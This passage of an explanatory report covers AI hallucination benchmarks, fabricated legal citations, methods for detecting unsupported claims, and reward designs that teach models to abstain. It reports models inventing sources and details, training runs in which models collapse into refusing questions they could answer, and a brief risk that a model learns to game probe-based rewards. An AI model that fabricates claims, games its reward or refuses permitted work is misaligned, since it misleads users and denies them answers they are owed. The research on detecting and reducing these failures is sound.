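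Without search, every other model did worse than GPT-5.2 thinking. Larger models hallucinated less than smaller ones from the same family, averaging 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. Reasoning before answering helped some models. In law, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, then rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at the highest. The amount of reasoning made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.5.

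The judge is instructed to fail a claim if the source supports only part of it, and to fail a reference if any detail in it is wrong, such as the year. A true sentence with a faulty citation therefore counts as a hallucination, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the statements were false. Outside coding, the judge ignores claims without a citation, so the rate doesn't measure errors in those.

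The judge is also less reliable on content than on references. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from research answers, and the judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of references but 87.9% of content. That much disagreement makes small differences between models doubtful, but not a fall from 84% to 30%.

### Why a real source may still not support the claim

For research questions, Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. The figures are again percentages of claims, and one claim can fail in both ways.

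| Model | Reference failures, search off → on | Content failures, search off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 → 7.0 | 83.9 → 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1 → 6.4 | 73.8 → 51.6 |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. Content failures fell by about two-thirds for Claude Opus 4.5 and by less than a third for GPT-5.2. Even with search, Claude Opus 4.5's content failures were still four times as common as its reference failures.

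Part of even that improvement comes from better references, because a claim can't be supported by a paper that doesn't exist. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cited a real paper and described it correctly but weren't supported by it. For Claude Opus 4.5, this share fell from about 45% to 23%. Search gave GPT-5.2 real papers to cite in place of invented ones, but its share hardly changed, going from 47% to 46%.

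A paper's content is harder to get right than its reference, partly because the reference is easier to find. One search result is usually enough to confirm a paper's title and authors, but its detailed findings often appear only in the full text. Fan and colleagues suggest that this also explains why models recall titles better than findings even before they search.

The models also couldn't open PDFs in their search results, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model that has only a title and perhaps an abstract, but has been told to give a detailed answer with citations, can fill in the details with what such a paper would probably contain.

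Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources than GPT, which more often found research papers. Fan and colleagues think this is the likely reason for the gap in content failures, so the gap may have more to do with what the models cited than how well they read it. An encyclopedia page is easy to open and usually makes general claims, so a model can summarise it accurately. But a doctor or researcher may need the original study, and the model with the lower hallucination rate would then be less useful than its score suggests.

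A retrieval system should obtain the full text of sources, including PDFs, and the model should find a supporting passage before it writes a sentence. Citing that passage instead of the whole document makes the sentence much quicker to check. If the system can obtain only an abstract, the answer should be no more specific than the abstract.

### How early mistakes return

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose over the three turns. A chatbot receives the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, each time it answers. If the first reply cites an invented paper, that paper becomes part of the text the model is continuing, which makes it more likely to appear again. The model has no separate record of which earlier statements someone has checked.

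Fan and colleagues counted how many incorrect references from the first turn the models repeated later in the research conversations. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166, or about 20%. With reasoning it repeated 19 of 152, or 12.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, or about 4%. These rates are low enough that repetition probably explains only part of the rise. A false statement can also influence a later answer without its citation reappearing, and follow-up questions tend to require more detailed answers, which are harder to support.

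In coding, hallucination rates fell as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the tasks becoming narrower, from "build X" to "fix this function", which leaves fewer chances to invent something.

In long research conversations, the practical remedy is to check references early. A user who finds a false one can start a new conversation with only the material that passed the check, because correcting the error later in the same conversation leaves the original in the model's context.

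### When the passages don't settle the question

For the part-time employee, the search might find only the page that gives full-time staff twelve weeks. The passage is accurate, current and about parental leave, but it is insufficient context because nobody could work out the part-time entitlement from it. A good answer would give the full-time rule and add that the passages don't cover part-time staff. A model may instead tell him he has twelve weeks and cite the handbook.

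*Sufficient Context* (2024) offers a way to separate this failure from misreading. One model labels the documents sufficient or insufficient to infer the answer to the question. Another model grades the final answer as correct, an abstention or a hallucination. A model does the grading because a correct answer may be worded differently from the answer key. Together, the two labels help show which part of a system needs fixing.

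| Answer | Sufficient passages | Insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The system worked | The model used its memory or guessed |
| Abstention | The model was too cautious | The model was right to abstain, but the search needs work |
| Wrong | The model misread the passages or ignored them | The search failed, and the model should have abstained |

A model can guess correctly even when the retrieved passages don't contain enough information to answer the question. These guesses are easy to overlook because they raise the accuracy score, but any passage the model cites won't support the claim, and its next guess may be wrong.

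A related experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests why partial information is risky. They asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. One was about the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, and another was about which gallery represented an artwork that doesn't exist. Models hallucinated more often about the real but obscure works and papers than about the invented ones, where they were more likely to abstain. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains some information about an obscure work, enough to make a guess worthwhile but too little to make it reliable. A retrieved passage that covers the right subject but lacks the needed detail may well have the same effect, though their experiment didn't test this.

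Tests may therefore be too easy when the information is entirely missing. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, which an industry website updated in August 2026, uses 204 questions to test whether models invent evidence for a metric that isn't in the document. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Most of the models did well, but the results don't show what happens when the document contains a similar metric, or the right metric for the wrong year.

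A system can test whether the retrieved passages are sufficient before it answers. If a model judges them insufficient, the system searches again with a different query, and after a few failures it abstains. The HalluHard judge searches for evidence in much the same way. The model can misjudge sufficiency, and the test can't detect a source that is wrong. An outdated handbook with a clear rule for part-time staff can pass the test even though the rule no longer applies.

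### Invented cases in court filings

Court cases are the best public record of the consequences of bad citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, lawyers used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against an airline. Their filing relied on at least six court decisions that didn't exist and included invented quotations from them. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the decisions, the lawyers who had cited them stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

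Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on AI-generated falsehoods. According to the software vendor Vaquill, the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, when Charlotin updated it on 10 October 2026.

The total has tripled in less than a year. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 cases in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 17 May 2026 the database had 1,455. It grew by about five cases a day both before and after May, so the rate of growth may have levelled off. The numbers depend on how quickly Charlotin learns of each decision, and they don't show what share of all filings contains invented cases.

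They also probably understate how often a real case is cited for an argument it doesn't support. This error is harder to catch than an invented case, because someone has to read the case rather than just look it up. In *Mata*, Charlotin counts seven instances of misrepresented case law and ten of fabricated case law. HalluHard's results suggest that misrepresentation will make up a larger share of the errors if lawyers move to tools with search.

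Specialist legal research tools that use retrieval still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. The library also describes a US state's court rule under which filers must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

### Checking one citation

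Fan and colleagues give an example of a claim that would pass a quick check. The claim, cited to "Wei et al., 2024", is that SimpleQA is a collection of challenging factual questions on a wide range of subjects, including time-sensitive ones.

**Does the source exist?** "Wei et al., 2024" could refer to either of two 2024 papers on factuality whose first author is J. Wei, one about short answers and the other about long ones. The name SimpleQA identifies the first, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Its authors and year match the citation, so the reference is sound. Many people would stop checking here, although search has already made citations of nonexistent sources uncommon.

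The sentence makes several claims about the questions, and each needs support in the paper. Two of these claims are that the questions cover diverse topics and that they test time-sensitive knowledge. The second is false, because the paper requires that "reference answers should not change over time", which rules out a question about the current prime minister. The judge therefore marked the whole sentence as a hallucination, even though the source is real and the rest of the sentence sounds right.

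The questions are hard for a model working from memory, and o4-mini answered only about a fifth of them correctly. With web search, GPT-5 thinking reached 95.1%. Calling the questions "challenging" without specifying for whom could lead someone choosing a test for a search-based assistant to pick one that is now too easy to be informative.

A corrected sentence would describe SimpleQA as a set of fact-seeking questions on diverse topics, with answers that should not change over time. To keep the word "challenging", a writer should add "for models without web search" and cite a source that compares scores with and without search.

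## Checking an answer for unsupported claims

Checking one sentence by hand can take several minutes, and a long answer may contain sixty claims. The two students who tested the HalluHard judge needed about ten hours for ten answers, because they had to understand the papers first. Software can check answers faster by splitting them into claims and looking each one up, by asking the model the same question repeatedly and comparing the replies, or by reading the model's internal activity as it writes.

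### Looking up each claim

Most claim checkers follow the design of *FActScore* (2023), which scores long texts such as biographies. A language model first splits the text into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each. "Ada Lovelace, a mathematician, was born in London in 1815" contains three. The program then looks for each fact in a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, and calculates

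FActScore = supported facts / all facts

A model's overall score is the average over the questions it answered. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, notes that this calculation assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts are equally important, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions are reasonable for biographies but less so for medical advice, where an error in the dose matters far more than an error in the year a drug went on sale.

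The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE, uses Google Search instead of a fixed source. For each claim, a model writes a query, reads the snippets that come back and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the snippets support the claim. *HalluLens* (2025) describes the accompanying measure, F1@K, which also accounts for how much an answer covers. K is the number of facts that readers would want. Suppose K is 60 and an answer gives 30 facts, 27 of them supported. Its precision is 27/30, or 0.9, but its recall is 27/60, or 0.45. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.6.

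The HalluHard judge, a current successor to SAFE, reads full documents, so an ambiguous snippet is less likely to make it accept a false claim. Fan and colleagues compared automatic judges with the students on whether a source supported a claim. SAFE agreed with the students on 81.8% of claims, an OpenAI model with its own web search on 84.9%, and the HalluHard judge on 87.9%. The students agreed with each other on 92.5%. The HalluHard judge matched the students on only about seven more claims than SAFE did, out of some 120, so the ranking is tentative. It took about as long as the OpenAI model with search and cost about a third as much.

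A claim checker can't detect errors in the source it checks against, and it doesn't detect omissions from an answer unless someone specifies what the answer should contain.

### Letting a model check its own draft

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to check claims with a series of prompts, without any search. The model writes a draft, writes questions to check its facts, answers those questions, and then revises the draft. In the paper's example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", it correctly answered Chicago, and the revised list left her out.

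The model should answer these questions without seeing the draft. If it can see a draft that gives Clinton's birthplace as New York, it is more likely to answer "New York". The check would then tend to repeat the error it was meant to find, much as invented references recur in long conversations.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this on biographies by Llama 65B, an open model from Meta.

| Method | What the model sees when it answers the questions | FActScore | Facts per biography |
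|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | – | 55.9 | 16.6 |
| Joint | The draft and all the questions | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Factored | One question at a time | 63.7 | 11.7 |
| Factor + revise | One question at a time, followed by a separate comparison with the draft | 71.4 | 12.3 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives roughly 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported facts per biography without verification, and 8.8 and 3.5 with the best method. The best method therefore halved the unsupported facts while losing about 0.5 supported facts per biography. Hiding the draft added only 3 points, while explicitly comparing the answers with the draft added almost 8. A system that answers the questions separately but skips this comparison would lose much of the benefit.

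Verification led to a greater loss of correct answers on lists of people born in a given city. The best version raised the share of correct names from 17% to 36%, but reduced the average number of correct names per list from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this loss relatively small, though it is more than a third of the correct names.

Only about 17% of the names in the original lists were right, yet the model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. Verification works by replacing a hard question with several easier ones. A model may know where Clinton was born without being able to list politicians born in New York. Similarly, the models that Calderon and colleagues tested could fail on a fact when the question was reversed.

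Open questions such as "When did the war start?" work better than yes/no questions such as "Did the war start in 1846?", because ChatGPT tended to agree with the suggested fact whether or not it was true. On one list task, open questions gave a precision of 0.22 and yes/no questions 0.19.

A model can't use its own knowledge to correct a fact it never learned. Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, did better than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification can confirm a wrong answer when it has no outside data, and combines the method with retrieval. Where search is available, it makes sense to use it to answer the verification questions.

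### Comparing several answers

If a model knows a fact, its repeated answers should agree on it, whereas invented details tend to change. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this to check text without seeing the model's internal workings. They had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages about people and other subjects, and then write 20 more versions of each. Another model judged whether each version supported each sentence of the original, scoring 0 for yes and 1 for no, and the average of these scores was the sentence's hallucination score.

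People had labelled 73% of the 1,908 sentences as wholly or partly false, so flagging sentences at random would have been right 73% of the time. Average precision (the share of flagged sentences that are false, averaged over all possible cut-offs) was 93% for SelfCheckGPT and at most 88% for methods that used the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to its own words.

The passages averaged eight sentences, so checking each passage against 20 versions took about 160 judgements. Four versions worked nearly as well, with scores that had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings of whole passages, compared with 0.78 for 20 versions. The correlation rose to 0.86 when Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 versions with an outside source, the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article.

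### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers word for word can make different wording look like disagreement. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings, but they give the same answer to a question about France's capital. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues measured disagreement between meanings instead.

Their method draws ten answers to a question. A language model then compares them in pairs and groups two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. The probability of a meaning, P(c), is the total probability of the answers in its group. Semantic entropy is

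SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where the sum runs over all the groups. The result is in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If the model's token probabilities aren't available, P(c) can simply be the share of the ten answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version worked about as well.

One of their examples is "What is the target of Sotorasib?", a cancer drug. The right answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answered G12D. Suppose seven of ten answers say G12C, two say G12D and one names another protein. The entropy is then

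−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

The semantic entropy of ten answers is −(1 × ln 1) = 0 if they all have the same meaning and ln 10, about 2.30, if they all have different meanings. An operator can choose a cut-off, perhaps 0.5, above which the system abstains or runs a search.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, averaged 0.69, and asking the model for the probability that its answer was true averaged 0.70.

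Grouping can go wrong when answers differ in detail. One model sometimes gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". A year doesn't imply a particular day, so the method put the answers in separate groups and reported uncertainty where there was hardly any.

Farquhar and colleagues combined sampling with claim splitting to check biographies written by GPT-4. They extracted 150 claims about 21 people and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then gave three new answers to each question. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, but it requires several new answers for every claim.

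### Errors that don't change

If all ten answers about Sotorasib were G12D, which is wrong, they would form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy would be 0, the same as for ten right answers. This is because semantic entropy measures whether answers agree, not whether they are true. The 7–2–1 split would also still score 0.80 if the seven were wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method targets only arbitrary errors, not those a model makes consistently, for example because it learned a common misconception. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues used has the same weakness.

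Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

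In four smaller models, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36–0.54 on consistent ones. The low figures follow almost directly from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors, since an error that never varies can't look less certain than a right answer. Other methods, including classifiers that read the model's internal activity, also did worse on consistent errors, which is more informative.

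A second model helps detect consistent errors, because different models tend to make different ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Tan and colleagues ran the first model's answers through a second model and combined classifiers trained on both models' activity. This raised the AUROC on consistent errors in every test, with the biggest gains when the second model was larger and from a different family. The method won't catch a misconception that both models learned.

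These were short trivia and science questions, and the models date from 2024. On the elementary prompts in Humanity's First Exam, most of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were lapses, which repeated sampling can expose. An operator can find out which kind of error is more common by asking the model a few hundred questions with known answers, ten times each, and counting the questions that get the same wrong answer every time.

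### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer of its network turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in them. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations as the model wrote them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

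p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest value among its tokens, since the error may lie in only part of the entity, such as the last two digits of "born in 2002".

Labelling is the expensive part. Obeso and colleagues had models write long, detailed answers, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to mark which entities had support. They counted entities with insufficient evidence as hallucinations, so they probably mislabelled some obscure but real names. When they tested this procedure on text with deliberately inserted errors, it found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Labelling mistakes affect both the probes' training and the scores below.

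The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. The LoRA probe also trains small additions to the model's layers. This improves detection but can alter what the model writes unless training penalises such changes.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
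| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes transferred well to medicine and even to mathematics, where there are usually no names to check, although the training data contained no HealthBench or MATH questions. They also worked on text by other models, typically with an AUROC only 0.02–0.04 lower than on their own model's text. Transfer from short answers to long ones was weaker: probes trained only on trivia questions scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

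Farquhar and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about such classifiers. Their classifiers averaged 0.69, below semantic entropy, and did worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions. But they used 400 training examples per set of questions, with one label per answer, whereas Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 examples and labelled individual entities. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement.

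An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many mistakes. When Obeso and colleagues set the LoRA probe to flag 10% of the genuine entities in LongFact answers, it caught 72% of the invented ones. In an answer with 60 entities, 12 of them invented, it would catch about nine and wrongly flag about five. If only three were invented, it would catch about two and wrongly flag about six, so most warnings would be false. At a given cut-off, most warnings will be false more often when the underlying model is better, because it invents fewer entities.

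Probes for entities can also miss false relations between real ones, such as a sentence that credits a real scientist with someone else's discovery. Obeso and colleagues also didn't train their probes to detect answers that contradict a supplied document. When they tried stopping the model whenever the probe's score passed a cut-off, they found that reducing hallucinations by a meaningful amount also eliminated about half of the correct answers. They concluded that the method wasn't yet reliable enough for commercial use.

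### Using probes to correct and train a model

Abstaining is a crude response to a warning, since the model can often correct or withdraw the doubtful claim instead. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, tested these alternatives. One probe finds factual claims as Google's Gemma 3 12B writes them, and another estimates how likely each is to be false. If the estimate is high enough, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct the claim. During reinforcement learning, two more probes score the retractions and corrections.

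The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of this, 10 percentage points came from the trained model inventing less and 13 from successful retractions and corrections. The other 35 came from inserting those changes while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The same monitoring and insertion reduced the untrained model's hallucinations by roughly 31%, so an operator could get about half the benefit without reinforcement learning.

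The monitor caught 56% of the hallucinations, and 85% of its warnings were right. The model corrected 22% of the hallucinations the monitor caught, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. The trained model made almost as many claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it hadn't improved just by saying less. The figures depend on a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, which supplied the probes' training labels and graded the final answers.

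Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps with Gemini and web search would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes. However, the model could learn to satisfy the probes without becoming more accurate. To make this harder, they ran the scoring probes on a frozen copy of the original model. They found no sign of this happening, but acknowledge that it might with longer training.

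*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) applies a similar idea to retrieval. Three versions of a model plan the search, select the evidence and write the answer. All three receive the same reward, which is based on how well the answer matches a reference and is reduced when a frozen classifier detects signs of hallucination in the model's attention layers.

### Choosing a check

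| Check | Access needed | Cost | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim lookup | The answer and a search tool or documents | Several searches and model calls per claim | Long answers where an error would be serious | Errors in the source |
| Sampling | The ability to ask the model again | Up to ten extra answers, plus comparisons | Short answers | Consistent errors |
| Probe | The activations of an open model | Costly labels once, then very little per answer | Long answers in large numbers | False relations between real entities |

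For short answers from a commercial model, sampling is the easiest method to set up. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give customers access to their models' activations, so customers can't attach a probe directly. They could run the text through an open model and probe that model instead, since probes transfer between models. But Obeso and colleagues found that detection was harder on text by larger models, probably because some of the true statements in it rely on facts a smaller model hasn't learned. A probe on an open model may therefore do much worse on text from the best commercial systems.

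For long answers, a small organisation is usually better off with claim lookup, because it needs no training data. If the answer came from retrieved passages, the checker can compare the claims with those first, and search for evidence only on claims the passages don't support. Chain-of-Verification is a fallback when no source is available, but passing it is weak evidence that a claim is true.

A service that produces thousands of long answers a day can use a probe to decide which claims to look up. In the example with 60 entities, 12 of them invented, the service would look up about 14 entities instead of 60 but leave three of the invented ones unchecked. Prasad and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which a more resource-intensive checker takes over when the probe's score is inconclusive. The service should look up every drug dose, legal citation or other detail where one error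 can do serious harm, whatever the probe's score.

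## Training models to be accurate and to say they do not know

Training can make a model less likely to give wrong answers, most directly by changing what reinforcement learning rewards. Rewards can encourage or discourage guessing, just as test scoring does. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average, so it is better than abstaining. If a wrong answer earns −1 and abstaining still earns 0, the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so abstaining is better.

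The second scheme, which researchers call a ternary reward, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It applies the threshold rule with a penalty of 1, so a model that maximized its expected reward would answer whenever its chance of being right was above 50%. Real models respond less predictably, and some end up refusing every question.

### How the reward changes the model

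Most of the experiments use a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model answers each training question several times, and a judge, usually another language model, compares the attempts with the known answer and scores them. The procedure then calculates each attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

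Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, of which one is right, five are wrong and two are abstentions. If only right answers earn a reward, the right answer has an advantage of 2.65, and the wrong answers and abstentions all have −0.38, so training discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. With the three-way reward (1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer), the average reward is −0.5. The right answer then has an advantage of 2.12, the abstentions 0.71 and the wrong answers −0.71, so abstaining becomes more likely.

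If five of the eight attempts were right, one was wrong and the other two were abstentions, the average reward would be 0.5 and each abstention would have an advantage of −0.71. The same reward encourages the model to abstain on questions it mostly gets wrong and discourages it from abstaining on those it mostly gets right, without anyone having to label in advance which questions it knows.

Older methods need labels showing which questions the model can't answer. In R-Tuning, developers find these questions in the training data, replace the correct answers with "I don't know", and train the model to imitate the result. The labels can go out of date as training changes what the model can recall.

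### What each avoided error costs

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the three-way reward to two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained the models on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark, then tested them on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives Llama's averages across the four tests. The wrong-answer rate is a share of all questions, unlike AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate.

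| Training | Without retrieval: right / wrong (%) | With retrieval: right / wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, but the prompt allows abstention | 32.1 / 53.1 | 37.7 / 54.1 |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7 / 63.3 | 52.2 / 47.7 |
| Three-way reward | 31.0 / 20.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 |

Without retrieval, the three-way reward reduced wrong answers by 32.6 per hundred questions and right answers by 1.1, or about one right answer lost for every 30 errors avoided. With retrieval, the model gave fewer wrong answers and more right ones.

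The three-way reward lost more right answers per error avoided when compared with the model that Wei and colleagues trained to maximise accuracy. Without retrieval, it lost about one right answer for every seven or eight errors avoided, and with retrieval, about one for every four. This comparison is fairer for a developer who will train the model anyway and only has to choose the reward.

Wei and colleagues also changed the reward for abstaining. On CRAG with retrieval, raising it from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 per hundred questions and right answers by 1.1. Raising it again to 0.5 cut wrong answers by only 3.6 more and right answers by another 6.1. As the reward rises, the model first gives up mostly bad guesses, then increasingly gives up answers that were probably right.

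In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the same reward on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They added "I don't know" as a fifth option and trained two smaller models on about 8,000 questions. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
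| Untrained | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

At a reward of 0.3, Qwen3 made 17 fewer errors per hundred questions than before training but also gave about 17 fewer right answers. On a test that subtracts one point per error, it would have scored no better than the untrained model. At a reward of 0, it gave ten fewer right answers and made as many errors as before. Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, but this table barely supports this. Their test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of several points may be due to chance.

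The change in Granite is too large for that explanation. It went from almost never abstaining at a reward of −0.25 to always abstaining at 0.3, so a reward that suits one model can work badly for another.

### Why models collapse into constant abstention

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure when training Llama 3.1 8B with the three-way reward on NaturalQuestions, a set of short factual questions. In one configuration, the model soon abstained on every question. Every attempt then earned a reward of 0, so every advantage was 0 and the model stopped learning.

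They traced this "abstention trap" to the start of training, when the model fails many questions on every attempt. Among the groups that affect how often the model abstains, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions. An abstention in such a group always has a positive advantage, so the model learned to abstain before it learned to recall more answers.

Training a model to abstain on hard questions can also make it abstain on easy ones, though in theory it should not. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to an internal signal, shared by all questions, that the model uses to decide whether to answer. If answering everything loses points on average, training pushes that signal towards abstention, and the model begins to refuse questions it could answer correctly.

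Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Che and colleagues prove that in their setting this penalty does not prevent the model from almost ceasing to answer. If p is the probability that the model answers, the effects of the reward and the penalty are both proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.001. Once the model has almost stopped answering, both effects are too weak to change its behavior.

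They tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a deliberately difficult mixture of questions. On 500 separate questions that the model could answer, the median probability that it would try fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer them, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run that differed only in removing the effect of the rewards on the hard questions, the model kept answering.

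A 7B version also collapsed by the tenth step, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then largely recovered. Che and colleagues ran that experiment only once, and in all their runs the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. It is still unknown whether refusals in ordinary prose behave the same way.

Subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones before training is a quick way to check their condition that answering everything must lose points. In Jha and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3 started at +38 and abstained on only 16% of questions when abstaining earned 0, while Granite started at −4 and abstained on 78%. Llama started at about −17 on NaturalQuestions, where Gao and colleagues saw the collapse, and at +5 on CRAG with retrieval, where Wei and colleagues didn't. But Qwen2.5 7B also started at about −17, on CRAG without retrieval,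 and after training it abstained on about two-thirds of the questions. A negative starting score is therefore a reason to watch the run closely, though some models that start below zero will not collapse.

A larger penalty makes collapse more likely, and GRPO may not apply it as intended. Suppose a wrong answer loses nine points, so the model should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. If a group of eight has one wrong answer and seven abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation gives the wrong answer an advantage of −2.65, the same as with a one-point penalty. A single right answer among seven abstentions would get +2.65. Once answers are this rare, training encourages the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, whatever penalty the developer chose.

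### Two ways to prevent the collapse

KARL, Gao and colleagues' method, bases the reward for abstaining on all of the model's attempts at the same question. An abstention gets −1 if at least one attempt is right and +1 if none is. Wrong answers get −1 in either case. The first stage of training applies this rule to half of the questions and rewards only right answers on the other half, so that the model learns to recall more before it learns caution. The second stage applies the rule to every question.

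The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on NaturalQuestions.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0 | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0 | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0 |
| Three-way reward | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6 | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 16.7 / 40.6 | 26.3 / 24.2 / 49.5 |

Gao and colleagues say that KARL reduces errors without sacrificing accuracy. This is true compared with the untrained models, both of which gave more right answers after KARL training. But Llama trained with KARL gave 13.6 fewer right answers and 27 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than Llama trained only for right answers, so it lost about one right answer for every two errors it avoided. The three-way reward lost two right answers for every three errors avoided.

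KARL also makes more errors than the three-way reward, so the better choice depends on how much an error matters. For Llama, KARL scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the credit for a right one. For Qwen2.5, the limit is about 0.75 times. KARL encourages answering because it penalises every abstention in a group if even one attempt is right. This makes it a poor choice for someone who wants a model to answer only when it is 90% sure.

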